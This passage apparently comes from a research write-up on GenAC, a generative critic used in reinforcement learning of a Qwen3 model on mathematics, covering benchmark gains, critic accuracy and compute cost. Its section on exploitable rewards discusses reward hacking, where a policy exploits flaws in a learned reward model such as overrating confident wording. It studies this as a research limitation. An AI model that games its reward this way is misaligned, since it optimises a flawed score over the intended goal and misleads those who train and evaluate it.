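The main experiment used GenAC to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics for 200 steps. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained ordinary critic. Two more runs of each baseline brought the averages to 50.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for VC-PPO, whose best run reached 51.2%. GenAC was run only once, so its lead of about one point over VC-PPO could partly be due to chance. Most of that lead came from AMC 2023 and the 2024 AIME, which have few problems, and GenAC scored slightly below VC-PPO's average on three of the other four benchmarks.

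The critic itself was more accurate than an ordinary critic. Given eight possible next segments, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. On science questions, which were not in its training data, its squared error was about half the ordinary critic's. The policy's scores still improved only modestly, which suggests that critic accuracy was not the main limit on learning in these runs, at least with λ = 1, where the critic supplies only a baseline.

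Shan and colleagues estimate that each GenAC update takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update. Including the critic's pretraining, the whole run takes about 4.5 times as much as GRPO. The comparison used equal numbers of updates, so it does not show which method is best for a given compute budget. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which covers more than 1,200 training runs, finds that critics justify their extra computation at small compute budgets but bring diminishing returns at larger ones. GenAC's critic is more accurate than an ordinary one, but it also takes more computation, so it must bring a larger benefit to justify its use. Using longer segments or training the critic on only some of its judgments would reduce the computation, but Shan and colleagues calculated these savings without testing how the changes would affect the policy.

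### Rewards that the policy can exploit

These experiments used verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics, so they do not show that describing the policy to a value model reduces the hacking of reward models learned from preferences. Even a critic that reasons would reproduce a reward model's errors. If the reward model overrated confident wording, the written reasoning of GenAC's critic might correctly identify a confident claim as false, but the critic would still get the highest reward for predicting the inflated score.

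It is also unclear how well the methods would work with learned rewards. V0's record contains only successes and failures, so it would need changes to handle a reward model's scores. Choi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a policy's internal states can predict rewards that are graded and noisier than an exact check.
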